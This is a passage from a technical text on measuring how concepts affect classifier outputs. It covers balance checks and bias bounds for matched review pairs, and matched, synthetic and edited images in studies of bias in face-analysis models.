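An average difference close to zero in the placebo pairs is weak evidence that the real comparison is unbiased. In the earlier example with 90% accurate food labels, the imbalance in food was 17 percentage points and added 0.32 stars to the estimated effect of ambiance, because good food is more common in reviews with positive ambiance. Both reviews in a placebo pair have positive ambiance, so this imbalance does not arise and the average difference is zero, even though the real estimate is biased.

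This check can detect problems that do not depend on the concept. For example, if the candidates come from a website with longer reviews, the placebo matches will also be too long. The average will also move away from zero if a few unusual reviews serve as matches for many others.

A better check for systematic imbalance keeps the real pairs but replaces the explained classifier with a *control classifier*, which ignores the target concept and responds to something else, such as length. In the earlier example, reviews that complain about the service are 40 words longer than reviews that praise it. A control classifier that only subtracts 0.1 stars for every ten words would show a 0.4-star "effect" of better service. An explained classifier half as sensitive to length would have an error of 0.2 stars.

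The control classifier's true effect must be zero. Some of the extra words describe what the waiter did, so the control should count only words in sentences that do not mention the service.

A trained control classifier can reveal imbalances that are missing from the labels, though for length it adds little to an SMD. When the analyst matches on food labels, the labels agree in every pair, so their SMD is zero. Suppose she trains a control classifier on other data to recognise good food, with the remarks about ambiance masked, and it is right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, it will find good food about 15 percentage points more often in the texts with positive ambiance than in their matches, close to the true imbalance of 17 points. A classifier trained on the same faulty labels may repeat their mistakes and find a smaller imbalance. She can use edit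 pairs to check that ambiance doesn't affect the classifier's predictions.

A check that detects no imbalance is informative only if it would have detected one large enough to matter. Brockschmidt and colleagues tested their method for measuring confounding on a randomised trial of HIV treatments, where it correctly found almost none. They then added artificial confounding to the same data, and the method identified the features responsible. An analyst can test her own checks by replacing some of the matches with reviews that describe better food and seeing whether the checks detect the difference.

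### Errors that cancel

Brockschmidt and colleagues also constructed an example in which a comparison looks unconfounded because two confounders offset each other. The treatment has no effect, and the treated and untreated groups have the same average outcome. The unadjusted comparison therefore gives the correct answer, zero, and so does adjusting for both confounders. But adjusting for only one gives 0.096 or 0.333, depending on which one. An analyst who had measured only one confounder might conclude that adjusting for it had uncovered a real effect.

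Both estimates are too high because the confounders interact. If two independent confounders had additive effects, one estimate would be too high and the other too low.

The ambiance pairs in the table are a simpler example of errors canceling. The imbalance in length adds 0.06 stars and the imbalance in service subtracts 0.06. If the analyst improves the matches on service alone, the total error rises from 0.08 to 0.14 stars. The same happens if she uses the same pairs on a classifier that ignores service but otherwise has the same sensitivities.

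A control classifier can miss imbalances that cancel each other out. In these pairs, good food is 4 points more common on the side with positive ambiance, and good service is 4 points less common. A control that responds equally to food and service would show an average difference of zero, so it is safer to use a separate control for each feature.

The sum of the absolute errors is also useful. Here it is 0.19 stars, compared with a net error of 0.08. The errors partly cancel, which makes the estimate more accurate for this classifier and these reviews, but that accuracy depends on the errors continuing to offset each other.

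### Differences that the tests cannot detect

Chen and colleagues stress that unmeasured confounding can bias the assignment within pairs to any extent, even when the RSV is 1. If nobody has measured how reviewers describe prices, a table of SMDs won't include it. A detector that takes the masked texts as input might pick up remarks about prices, but with few training pairs it might miss them, and the result would look the same as if the texts were balanced.

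Masking also leaves some differences untestable. The sentence "The terrace was utterly, ridiculously divine" praises the ambiance and shows that the reviewer tends to exaggerate. If the analyst removes the sentence, the detector cannot use the exaggeration, but if she keeps it, the detector can succeed by recognising the praise. Either way, the test does not show whether reviewers who like the ambiance also tend to exaggerate.

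Even a complete list of differences would not show which ones the target concept caused. Suppose reviews that complain about the service have 25 extra words in sentences that do not mention it, and these words lower the classifier's rating by 0.125 stars. People who complain about service may be wordier than others, or bad service may make anyone write more. The texts and the classifier's outputs could be identical in both cases, but the 0.125 stars are an error in the first case and part of the total effect of service in the second.

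## Bounding the bias that remains

An analyst who cannot rule out an imbalance can still ask how much bias it could cause. Any useful answer combines quantities she can measure with an assumption about what she cannot observe.

### Distance times sensitivity

The error of a matched difference is f(m) − f(x′), the gap between the classifier's outputs on the match and on the counterfactual text. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between two texts, then

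|f(m) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(m, x′)

and the bias of the average is at most L times the average distance. L is called a *Lipschitz constant*. The counterfactual text is missing, so the analyst can't measure its distance from the match. But if the distance counts only features that the target concept does not affect, x′ has the same features as x, and she can use the distance within the pair instead.

Suppose food quality, scored from 0 to 10, is the only such feature, and a one-point difference changes the rating by at most 0.3 stars. If the two reviews in a pair differ by two points on average, the bias is at most 0.6 stars. L alone gives no tighter bound for nearest matches, because the bias would equal the bound for a classifier whose rating fell by L for every unit of distance from the nearest candidate.

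The bound is usually useless for whole texts. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the usual definition of L applies to vectors of numbers, so researchers working with text use the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Turning "We hated our afternoon" into "We loved our afternoon" takes three replacements, and human raters gave these CEBaB texts one star and five stars. A classifier that agrees with those ratings has an L of at least 4/3 stars per character. If the average match is 30 characters away from the counterfactual text, the bound is at least 40 stars, even though two ratings can differ by at most 4.

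In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained text classifiers to have a small L. On a dataset of news articles, they could guarantee a correct prediction after any single-character change for 38.8% of texts, and after any two changes for 13.9%. Matched reviews differ by far more than the one or two characters these guarantees cover.

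Measuring distance between a transformer's input vectors doesn't help either. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained with a calculable upper limit on L. A model with a limit below 10 predicted 21% of the next word fragments correctly. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴. The true L may be much smaller, since computing it exactly is hard and the model's internal values stayed far from the worst case. But even an L of 10 stars per unit would allow 5 stars of bias at a distance of 0.5.

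A tighter bound requires a smaller L or a stronger assumption about the shape of the response. L only has to hold for texts like those in the dataset, and only for a few features. If the response to food is also linear, differences in opposite directions cancel. If the average difference after cancellation is 0.4 points, the bias in the example is at most 0.12 stars instead of 0.6.

Armstrong and Kolesár (2017), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, show how to widen a confidence interval to cover the worst bias that a given L allows. In the job-training data, this bias made up a substantial part of the interval's width. They also prove that researchers must choose L in advance, and recommend reporting intervals for a range of values. An analyst of a classifier can at least edit some texts and measure how fast the output changes.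 The steepest change she finds is only a lower bound on L, because a steeper one may exist elsewhere.

### The omitted-variable bound

The distance bound covers only features that enter the distance. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the bias from omitted features. It applies to an estimate that fully adjusts for the measured features z, such as one from exact matches on labels. If the matches are inexact, residual imbalance in z adds to the bias.

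The analyst can estimate two of the formula's quantities. One is σ², the average squared error of an outcome regression on the target concept and z. The other, with e(z) for the propensity score, is

ν² = E[ 1 / ( e(z) · (1 − e(z)) ) ]

ν² equals 4 if every text is equally likely to have either value of the concept, and grows as overlap gets worse. Lin and colleagues apply the formula to text and call σ² *fidelity* and ν² *overlap*, although smaller values are better for both.

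The analyst has to make assumptions about the other quantities:

- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted features would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which ν² would rise if the propensity score also used the omitted features.
- ρ, between −1 and 1, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the regression and in the weights 1/e(z) and 1/(1 − e(z)).

The size of the bias is then

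|bias| = |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν ≤ C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

Lin and colleagues use the inequality, which assumes the worst about ρ.

### A bound by hand

In an earlier example, matching on food labels that were 90% accurate left the estimated effect of ambiance 0.32 stars too high, at 1.59 instead of 1.27. The omitted feature is the food's actual quality. Suppose the regression on ambiance and food labels has a typical error σ of 0.80 stars.

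1. Among reviews labelled "good food", which make up 58% of the total, 64% have positive ambiance. Among the others, 31% do. So ν² = 0.58/(0.64 × 0.36) + 0.42/(0.31 × 0.69) = 4.48, and ν = 2.12.
2. If the analyst knew the food's actual quality, the two propensity scores would be 67% and 25%, and ν² would be 4.83. So C_D² = (4.83 − 4.48)/4.48 = 0.08, and C_D = 0.28.
3. Among reviews with the same ambiance and food label, actual food quality (0 or 1) still has an average variance of 0.0818. At 1.90 stars for good food, this contributes 0.0818 × 1.90² = 0.295 to σ², which is 0.64. So C_Y² = 0.46, and C_Y = 0.68.
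4. The bound is 0.68 × 0.28 × 0.80 × 2.12 = 0.32 stars.

The bound is almost equal to the actual bias because ρ is about 0.98 here. In a study of retirement savings, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that |ρ| was at most 0.5 for every measured feature, so they also reported results with |ρ| set to 0.5. Using 0.5 in this example would have given a bound of 0.16 stars, half the actual bias.

A real analyst would know only that σν = 1.69 stars, so the bias is at most 1.69 · C_Y · C_D. Lin and colleagues define the *robustness value* as the estimate divided by σν, here 1.59/1.69 = 0.94. If C_Y · C_D is smaller than that, the true effect must have the same sign as the estimate. The actual product is 0.19, so the estimate has the correct sign. The ranking of the effects is less certain, because if the effect of service is known to be 1.42 stars, a product of 0.10 is enough to put ambiance below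 it.

Chernozhukov and colleagues use the same name for a different measure. It is the percentage that omitted features would have to explain of both the leftover variation in the outcome and the variation in the full weights for the confidence interval to reach zero. Ignoring sampling error, it would be about 60% for the sign in this example and 10% for the ranking.

### Richer representations

A richer representation of the text predicts the output better, which lowers σ, but it also predicts the target concept better, which raises ν. The table shows this for the same example.

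| Adjustment for food | Estimate | Actual bias | σ | ν | σν | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 0.98 |
| Labels with 90% accuracy | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 2.12 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| Actual quality | 1.27 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.20 | 1.29 | 0.98 |

Here the better fit outweighs the worse overlap, so σν falls. An embedding that reveals the ambiance can raise σν instead. If it lowers σ from 0.80 to 0.40 but pushes every propensity score to 0.01 or 0.99, ν rises to about 10 and σν to 4. Masking the words that express the concept can prevent much of this.

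The robustness value measures how much omission an estimate can tolerate, but it can't be used to tell which estimate is closest to the truth. It is as high with no adjustment as with perfect adjustment, because confounding inflates the estimate in the numerator. It also doesn't account for how much each representation omits.

### Two experiments

Lin and colleagues first tested their method on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes that depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time while adjusting for two to nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, the estimates generally came closer to the known effects, σ² fell and ν² rose. But for several of the estimated effects, going from two adjustment categories to about five brought no improvement. The robustness value mostly rose along with accuracy.

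In a second version, the votes depended non-linearly on the words. For internet slang, the robustness value stayed level up to six categories, then fell sharply as the estimate began to move away from the true effect. Adding the last category made overlap much worse. A drop in the robustness value can therefore indicate that a representation has become too rich.

The other experiment used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their body weight, and the reference effect came from a clinical trial. Lin and colleagues represented the rest of each post in 11 ways, from word categories to embeddings. Every 95% confidence interval contained both the trial's result and zero. Most point estimates correctly favoured tirzepatide, but the data could not show that either drug worked better.

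Robustness values were highest for SenteCon-Empath, which uses a language model to help score texts on named categories, and for a set of seven facts that GPT-3.5 extracted from each post. The SenteCon-Empath estimate was the closest to the trial's result, and the estimate based on GPT-3.5's facts was too low. The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved its overlap and moved its estimate into the trial's confidence interval. For several other representations, the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. This shows how unreliable these figures can be with about 5,000 posts.

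The reference is also imperfect, because the trial enrolled patients with type 2 diabetes while the posts came from weight-loss forums. Because the intervals are so wide, the experiment gives little evidence that the robustness value identifies the best representation.

### Choosing the sensitivity parameters

To get plausible values for C_Y and C_D, an analyst can leave out a concept she has measured and see how much is lost. She refits the regression and the propensity model without it, then calculates

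C_Y² = E[ (g_with − g_without)² ] / σ²_without

C_D² = ( ν²_with − ν²_without ) / ν²_without

where g is the regression's prediction. If she leaves out the food labels in the example, C_Y is 0.63 and C_D is 0.35. Assuming that whatever else is missing matters as much as the food labels do, she gets a bound of 0.37 stars and a range from 1.22 to 1.96 for the effect of ambiance. This contains the true effect, 1.27. Had she used a weaker concept whose product C_Y · C_D was a quarter as large, the bound would have been 0.09 stars and the range would have missed it.

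Lin and colleagues calibrated the SenteCon-Empath estimate this way by leaving out the categories for movement, science, exercise and healing one at a time. None of these omissions brought the lower limit close to zero. Masking drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" lowered the limit much more, but it stayed positive. The limit accounts for omitted features but not sampling error, and the confidence interval already included zero.

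The method assumes that all the unknown features *together* matter no more than the one left out. Many weak features can violate this assumption. A concept can also seem unimportant because the remaining features partly replace it. For example, if food and service usually go together, leaving out food has little effect if service is kept.

Knowledge of the subject can help bound the bias. In the savings study, Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated that eligibility for a company pension plan raised people's financial assets by about $9,000. Employers differ in how much they add to employees' contributions. The researchers used the usual maximum employer contribution to calculate that these differences could explain about 4% of the leftover variation in assets, and they assumed about 3% for eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, so the effect would still be positive after allowing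 for sampling error. An omitted feature as important as income could have overturned the result, but they considered that implausible. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about what a neural network has learned.

A follow-up by Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, suggests that no default value of ρ · C_Y · C_D suits every task. They trained models to withstand omitted features of an assumed strength, then tested them on texts that differed systematically from the training texts. The best assumed strength was about 0.8 for rating how positive a sentence is and 0.06 for detecting hate speech. They also show how to infer the strength from a known answer, by raising the assumed value until the bound reaches the observed error. An analyst with edit pairs for one concept could do the same and apply the result to other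 concepts, if she assumes that they are confounded to a similar degree.

Another option is to limit how much the omitted features can change the odds of having the concept. The residual sensitivity value is based on a similar limit. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that such worst-case limits are stricter than necessary, because the bias depends on an average. In the example, when a review has bad food but the label "good food", the odds that it has positive ambiance are 5.3 times lower than its label suggests. A limit of 5.3 would allow a C_D of 1.07, but the actual value is 0.28, because few reviews have wrong labels.

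### When the outcome is a classifier's output

The formula was designed for outcomes such as human readers' responses. Two readers can react differently to the same text, so part of σ² is noise that no feature of the text could explain, and C_Y is less than 1. A fixed classifier adds no such noise, so apart from any curvature or interactions that the regression failed to learn, σ² comes entirely from omitted text. If the omitted features include everything in the text that the concept did not cause, C_Y is exactly 1 and the bound becomes

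|bias| ≤ C_D · σ · ν

The analyst then only has to judge C_D. In the example, the bound rises from 0.32 to almost 0.5 stars because σ now also includes quirks of style that affect the rating but are unrelated to ambiance.

In return, better features can in principle reduce σ almost to zero for a classifier, because they can explain nearly all of its output. In a study of readers, σ can't fall below the noise in their responses. If better features reduced the classifier's σ to 0.20 stars with ν and C_D unchanged, the bound would be 0.12 stars. The features must not do this by revealing the target concept, because that would increase ν. A prompted language model that samples its answers adds noise, but averaging several runs removes most of it.

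If an analyst suspects that price affects a classifier's output, she can also learn more about C_Y by editing remarks about price and measuring how the output changes. She can't use these edits to measure how strongly price is associated with ambiance in the original reviews, which determines C_D.

### Residual treatment discrepancy

The detector described earlier measures whether the remaining text still predicts the concept. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, turns a similar measurement into a bound. The analyst holds out part of the data, for example the sentences about food, and condenses the rest into a summary Z. The *residual treatment discrepancy* is

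D = √( E[ ( q(T, Z) − e(Z) )² ] )

where e(Z) is the probability of the concept given the summary, and q(T, Z) is the probability given the summary, the held-out part and any other measured features. D is zero if the held-out part adds nothing to the prediction. If e(Z) always lies between η and 1 − η,

|bias| ≤ Γ · D / ( η · (1 − η) )

In the example, let Z be the food label and suppose the held-out sentences reveal the food's actual quality. Then D is 0.12, η is 0.31 and the bound is 0.58 · Γ. Γ measures how much the average output can change when the distribution of the held-out and other measured features changes by a given amount. Here Γ is 0.66 stars, so the bound is 0.39 stars, and the actual bias is 0.32 stars.

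This calculation is possible only because the example has no hidden features. In practice, nobody observes Γ, and it becomes large when the held-out part poorly predicts the confounder. If reviewers' remarks about food don't indicate price, D can be zero while price still biases the estimate. The held-out part must also be related to the target concept only through the confounder and the retained features. A sentence such as "The food was cold, like the room" breaks this condition. Jung's simulations tested the accuracy of the estimates but not the tightness of the bound.

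*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) covers a case that needs fewer assumptions. If the full set of features is sufficient for adjustment and only compressing it loses information, comparing propensity scores from the full and compressed features gives a bound on the bias. The full set cannot be the whole text, because overlap would then fail. It could be a long list of labels, but the bound would then leave out bias from anything unlabeled.

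### A bound without untestable assumptions

Each of these bounds requires an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the data, whether about the value of L and the completeness of the feature set, the strength of what was omitted, or the value of Γ. Even if L is mathematically certified, we still don't know how far the match is from the counterfactual text, because nobody has seen that text.

Bounds based on the limits of the output scale do not require this assumption. The lobster review received 3.4 stars, and its counterfactual must receive between 1 and 5, so the effect of better service is between −2.4 and 1.6 stars. The matched estimate of 1.5 is therefore at most 0.1 stars too low, but it could be up to 3.9 stars too high. The same calculation works for averages, but the range is always 4 stars wide and always includes zero, so it cannot establish the sign of an effect.

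If the analyst assumes that better service never lowers a rating, the range shrinks to between 0 and 1.6 stars. She can look for exceptions by editing reviews and running the classifier on them. Finding none would make the assumption more plausible without proving it.

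## Matched images

Photos with the same labels can differ as much as reviews with the same labels can. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether eyeglasses affect a classifier that predicts a person's gender. She matches each photo of someone wearing glasses to a photo of someone of the same gender and age group without glasses. The two photos may still differ in hairstyle, pose, lighting and background, and few image datasets label all of these. As with text, each difference adds to the error in proportion to how strongly it affects the classifier's output.

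Some of these differences are easy to measure or remove. Software can measure the brightness of a face or the angle of a head, and an analyst can replace the background without changing the face. In a review, only surface features such as length are this easy to measure.

The target concept is harder to isolate in images than in text because no list of words defines it. An analyst can mask the words "rude waiter", but signs of age or gender are spread over the face, hair and clothes. Analysts also rely on models to label the images, and the models' mistakes can differ between groups. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, combined two commercial services to detect facial hair. The combination correctly classified 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven black men.

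### Concepts confounded by design

Goyal and colleagues built confounded datasets in which they could also measure the true effect. Besides the coloured bars, they used photos of bathrooms and showers and pasted the same object into some of them. In one version, 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object. They trained a classifier to tell the rooms apart, then added or removed the object and recorded the change in the classifier's output. They compared this change with the simple difference in mean output between images with and without the object.

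They also trained gender classifiers on celebrity photos, chosen so that blond hair was more common among the women. No exact counterfactual exists for a real photo, so the reference effect comes from StarGAN, a model that recolours hair realistically.

| Concept | Share in each class | Reference effect | Simple difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Colour of a bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
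| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 |

With a 60/40 split, confounding alone gives a difference of 0.2, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example with bars. This is nearly all of the 0.21 in the first row. The absolute error is larger when the correlation is strong, but the classifier then does use the concept, so the relative error is smaller. For blond hair, the simple difference is three times too high with the weak correlation and 44% too high with the strong one.

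The simple difference can also distort comparisons between classifiers. For blond hair, the reference effect was practically the same with a 98/2 split (0.45) as with a 95/5 split (0.47), but the simple difference fell from 0.71 to 0.64. In another dataset, where colour was correlated with handwritten digits, the simple difference was between 0.06 and 0.07 too high at all seven levels of correlation, so the error hardly affected comparisons between classifiers.

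Matching on orientation would remove the confounding for the bars, although with a 99/1 split only one horizontal bar in 100 is green. For the celebrities, an analyst could match blond women to dark-haired women, but the pairs might still differ in age, makeup or lighting.

Goyal and colleagues instead trained a model to generate images with a given class and concept. One of their estimators compares two generated images, and the other compares a real image with a generated counterfactual. For the bars with a 99/1 split, the first estimate was 0.59 and the second was 0.30, while the true effect was 0.58. Comparing two generated images probably works better because the generator's side effects cancel, as they do when a text is rewritten twice. For blond hair, comparing real with generated images came closer to the reference, but the StarGAN reference also compares real with generated images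 and may have the same errors.

### Synthetic faces that vary in one attribute

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of six parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. The classifiers had much higher error rates for dark-skinned women than for other groups. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, pointed out that skin colour is correlated with hair length in these portraits, since almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that uses short hair as evidence that someone is a man would make more mistakes on dark-skinned women even if it didn't use skin colour.

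To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces with StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face.

1. They generated 5,000 random faces and had people rate them on attributes such as skin colour, hair length and gender.
2. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the numbers. The model's coefficients form a direction n, and moving the numbers in that direction changes the attribute.
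3. They removed the overlap between directions. For hair length h and gender g alone, the corrected direction is n_h − ( n_h · n_g / n_g · n_g ) n_g. A step in this direction leaves the predicted gender unchanged. Without the correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
4. From each of 1,000 starting points, they generated eight faces with every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

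They call such a set of matched faces a *transect*. The correction keeps only the linear prediction constant, so a face can still change in unintended ways. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore had people rate the 8,000 new faces too. Five people rated each face on gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. The two rounds took 520,000 ratings and cost about $6,000, at 1.2 cents per rating. The researchers then removed faces that looked fake, ambiguous or younger than adult, which left 5,335.

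The ratings replaced the values that the generator was supposed to produce. Sometimes a face intended to be female looked male to the raters, and the analysis then counted it as male. To adjust for accidental changes, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's mistakes from all the rated attributes at once:

log odds of a mistake = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · xⱼ

Each xⱼ is 1 if the face has a given attribute, such as a beard, and 0 otherwise. Beards have their own coefficient, so their effect is not attributed to hair length even if longer hair often comes with a beard. As with any outcome regression, this works only for measured attributes.

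Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers. On the parliamentary portraits, both made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the synthetic faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. The portrait results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the synthetic-face results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

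Two unintended changes to the images complicate the findings. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard. The beard makes him easier to recognise as a man, which probably explains why long hair did not raise the error rate for men. When the method made a dark-skinned man look female, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings lowered the error rate for dark-skinned women and may have hidden an effect of skin colour.

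Later studies varied more attributes. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) varied pose, lighting, expression and age separately and collected over 500,000 human ratings. Pose and expression affected the face recognition systems more than age and lighting did. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used faces generated in the same way to study CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption such as "a photo of a friendly person" fits an image. Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them as much as age. If younger people smile more in photographs, comparing age groups without matching on expression would therefore bias the estimated effect of age.

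Hausladen and colleagues found that the largest differences were between individual faces of the same race and gender. This is a problem for matching real photographs, because a match usually shows a different person. Even the synthetic faces differed slightly in brightness between demographic groups.

### Hairstyle and the gender gap in face recognition

A face recognition system gives two photos a similarity score. It makes a mistake when photos of different people score too high or photos of the same person score too low. Both mistakes are more common for women. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) found that women's hairstyles hide more of the face on average, which suggests that part of the gap comes from hair.

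Bhatta and colleagues tested this by matching police mugshots. After removing photos of bald people and people with facial hair, they matched each photo of a woman to the photo of a man whose hair covered the most similar part of the image. They kept a pair only if the overlap between the two hair regions was more than 80% of their union.

The table shows the gap between women's and men's similarity scores for ArcFace, a widely used system. The gap is measured in d-prime, which has the same formula as the standardized mean difference. The last column gives the average gap in random subsets the same size as the matched subset, with the standard deviation in brackets.

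| Photos compared | All photos | Matched on hair | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, black | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.503 (0.019) |
| Different people, white | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.235 (0.030) |
| Same person, black | 0.283 | 0.003 | 0.305 (0.147) |
| Same person, white | 0.208 | 0.004 | 0.402 (0.252) |

Matching narrowed the gap in every row, but the evidence is much stronger in the first row, where the matched gap is about 20 standard deviations below the random average, compared with about two or fewer in the other rows. The near-zero gaps for photos of the same person come from very few pairs. Matching kept only 9% of the photos of black women and 6% of those of white women, so the results apply to women whose hair resembles that of some clean-shaven man in the data.

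Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, studied more varied photos instead of mugshots. They first selected photos with similar pose, brightness and image quality, then balanced how much of the face was visible, and finally removed men with facial hair. For two photos of the same person, ArcFace's gender gap changed as follows:

| Balanced on | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
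|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, brightness and quality | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Also visible face area | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Also facial hair | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The last step widened the gap for all four groups and left it far larger than at the start for black and Indian people. A likely reason is that two photos of a man look less alike when he has a beard in only one of them. This lowers men's scores, just as hair over the face lowers women's, so the beards had made the gap look smaller. For photos of different people, balancing the visible face area narrowed the gap for black people but more than doubled it for Indian people.

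The unmatched gap is a natural effect, which is the right measure for an airport that wants to know how often its gates will fail for women. A developer who wants to know whether the system handles women's faces as well as men's needs something closer to the isolated effect, with hair held fixed. This control is still needed when the training data are more balanced. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) reports that a system trained on equal numbers of bearded and clean-shaven faces still had different accuracy for the two.

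### Pairs made with image editors

An analyst can now use an image editor to change one attribute of a real photo and get two images of the same person. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes changing the apparent sex of people in photos with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The researchers also filtered the results, since earlier editing methods had often changed other attributes too.

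Image-editing methods can learn the same correlations that confound real photos. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives the example of a method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it made them look older, because age and beards were correlated among the men in the data.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in 5,040 edited portraits. They gave three editors 84 photos and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a cleaner or a chief executive. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, but the editors lightened the skin in 62–71% of the images. They did so in 44% of the portraits of white people and 72–75% of those of black and Indian people. An analyst who used these edits to measure how a cleaner's uniform affects a hiring model would also measure the model's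 response to lighter skin, and the error would differ by race.

These percentages come from two AI models that judged the edits. On a sample of 500 images, the average lightening seen by human raters was only about a third as large, though they also found differences between racial groups. When Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's appearance to the instructions for one editor, unwanted changes in apparent race fell sharply for black people and stayed about the same for white people, who had few to begin with. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) reports that, in one of its two datasets, every editor made the most unrequested changes to dark-skinned men.

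In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used edited photos to test models that answer questions about images. They took 48 photos of people in six occupations and had an editor produce ten versions of each, with different combinations of race and gender. The editor had to keep the clothes, pose, background and expression the same. As in RATE, all the comparisons are between edited versions.

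The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were concentrated on the face. But the area outside the face is usually larger. If the face filled a tenth of the image, the changes outside it would add up to more than those inside, though many might be too faint to matter. The expression also changed in 12.1% of the images. When Chen, Huang and colleagues removed these images and asked the models again which person looked safer to approach, the models' preferences between groups shifted by 7 percentage points on average but kept a similar pattern.

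Editing only the face can also put a woman's face on a man's body. The models' salary estimates were 11% higher for men than for women when the new face matched the original person's gender, and 15% higher when it did not. But splitting the images this way brings back some confounding. In the matching group, all the male faces come from photos of men and all the female faces from photos of women, so clothes and background can differ between the genders again.

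For one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chen, Huang and colleagues compared results from the edited photos with results from ordinary ones. They measured how far each group's distribution of answers was from the overall distribution. For black people, the distance for salary was 19.4 in ordinary photos and 3.9 in edited ones, while the distance for education rose from 2.5 to 4.9. Controlling the background can reveal a difference as well as reduce one, although the two sets of photos also show different people.

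### When the edit itself changes the score

An edit can affect a model's output simply because the image is no longer in its original state. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested this on four models that score how good an image looks and that developers use to select training data. Xu took 210 real photos and 54 faces from a diffusion model, and lightened or darkened the skin in small steps without changing the other pixels.

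The scorer LAION-Aesthetics rated the lighter-skinned versions of generated faces 0.211 lower than the darker versions, but on real photos it rated the lighter versions 0.032 higher. Xu attributes the first result to the way the diffusion model renders different skin tones. But both versions of an image have the same composition and background, so these can affect the difference only through an interaction, by changing how much skin lightness affects the score. An effect measured on generated faces may therefore be correct for those faces and still wrong for real ones.

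LAION-Aesthetics scored the real photos higher unedited than with the skin lightened or darkened. To test whether skin was the reason, Xu made a placebo edit that changed the lightness of everything except the skin. This lowered scores 0.81 times as much as the skin edits did (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19), so most or all of the penalty seems to come from editing in general. An analyst who compared only originals with darkened versions would have mistaken it for a bias against dark skin. Comparing lightened with darkened versions largely cancels the penalty.

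Not every attribute can be edited this cleanly. Xu proposes three conditions: the edit must change the attribute without altering the composition, it must be reversible and leave few artefacts, and there must be a reliable way to measure the attribute. Skin lightness meets all three, but body width meets none. Widening or narrowing a person's torso distorts the image, and scores from LAION-Aesthetics and the other three models fell as the distortion increased. Across the edited images, score had a correlation of −0.40 with distortion and almost zero with measured body width. However, the measured width barely changed with the edits, so the near-zero correlation does not show that the models ignore body width.
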